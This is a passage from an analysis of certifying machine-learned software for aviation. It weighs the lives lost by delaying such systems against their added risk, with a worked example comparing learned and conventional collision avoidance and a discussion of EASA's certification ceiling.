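Keeping a useful system out of aircraft can also lead to deaths. The best example is enhanced ground proximity warning systems, which alert crews who are about to fly a working aircraft into terrain. Rushby writes that such accidents used to cause half of all aviation deaths, and that these systems, which only software makes possible, have largely eliminated them. If regulators had kept the systems out of aircraft until someone could prove their software perfect, many more people would have died.

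There seems to be no published estimate of how many accidents learned perception would prevent. Any estimate would have to compare it with the best conventional alternative, not with having no system. Suppose a certain kind of collision happens ten times in 10 million flight hours. A conventional system would prevent six of these, while a learned one would prevent eight but cause one accident every 20 million hours. The learned system would then prevent a net 7.5 accidents per 10 million hours compared with no system, but only 1.5 more than the conventional one.

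For a fleet that flies 20 million hours a year, each year of delay would then result in three more accidents. But if the learned system caused two accidents per 10 million hours instead of 0.5, it would be no safer than the conventional system.

The added risk is real, although nobody can yet quantify it well. Cofer (2023) presented a learned collision-avoidance network that turned away correctly when two nearby aircraft were flying in the same direction, but verification showed that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at minimum distance. Most camera errors would be harder to find this way. For cars, Luettig and colleagues cite 400 crashes in the United States between June 2021 and May 2022 involving partly automated driving, but without the distance driven and a comparable figure for ordinary cars, nobody can say whether the systems made driving safer or more dangerous.

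EASA's ceiling probably causes only part of the harm of excluding learned software. In a review of published research, Luettig and colleagues classed only three of the proposed aerospace applications as hazardous, though researchers may have avoided critical functions because they expected regulators to refuse them. Many potentially life-saving uses, such as warning a pilot about another aircraft, could fit within level C. Raising the ceiling would not help these systems, which still lack an agreed way to show that they meet existing requirements. A higher ceiling would matter most where no pilot can act on a warning.
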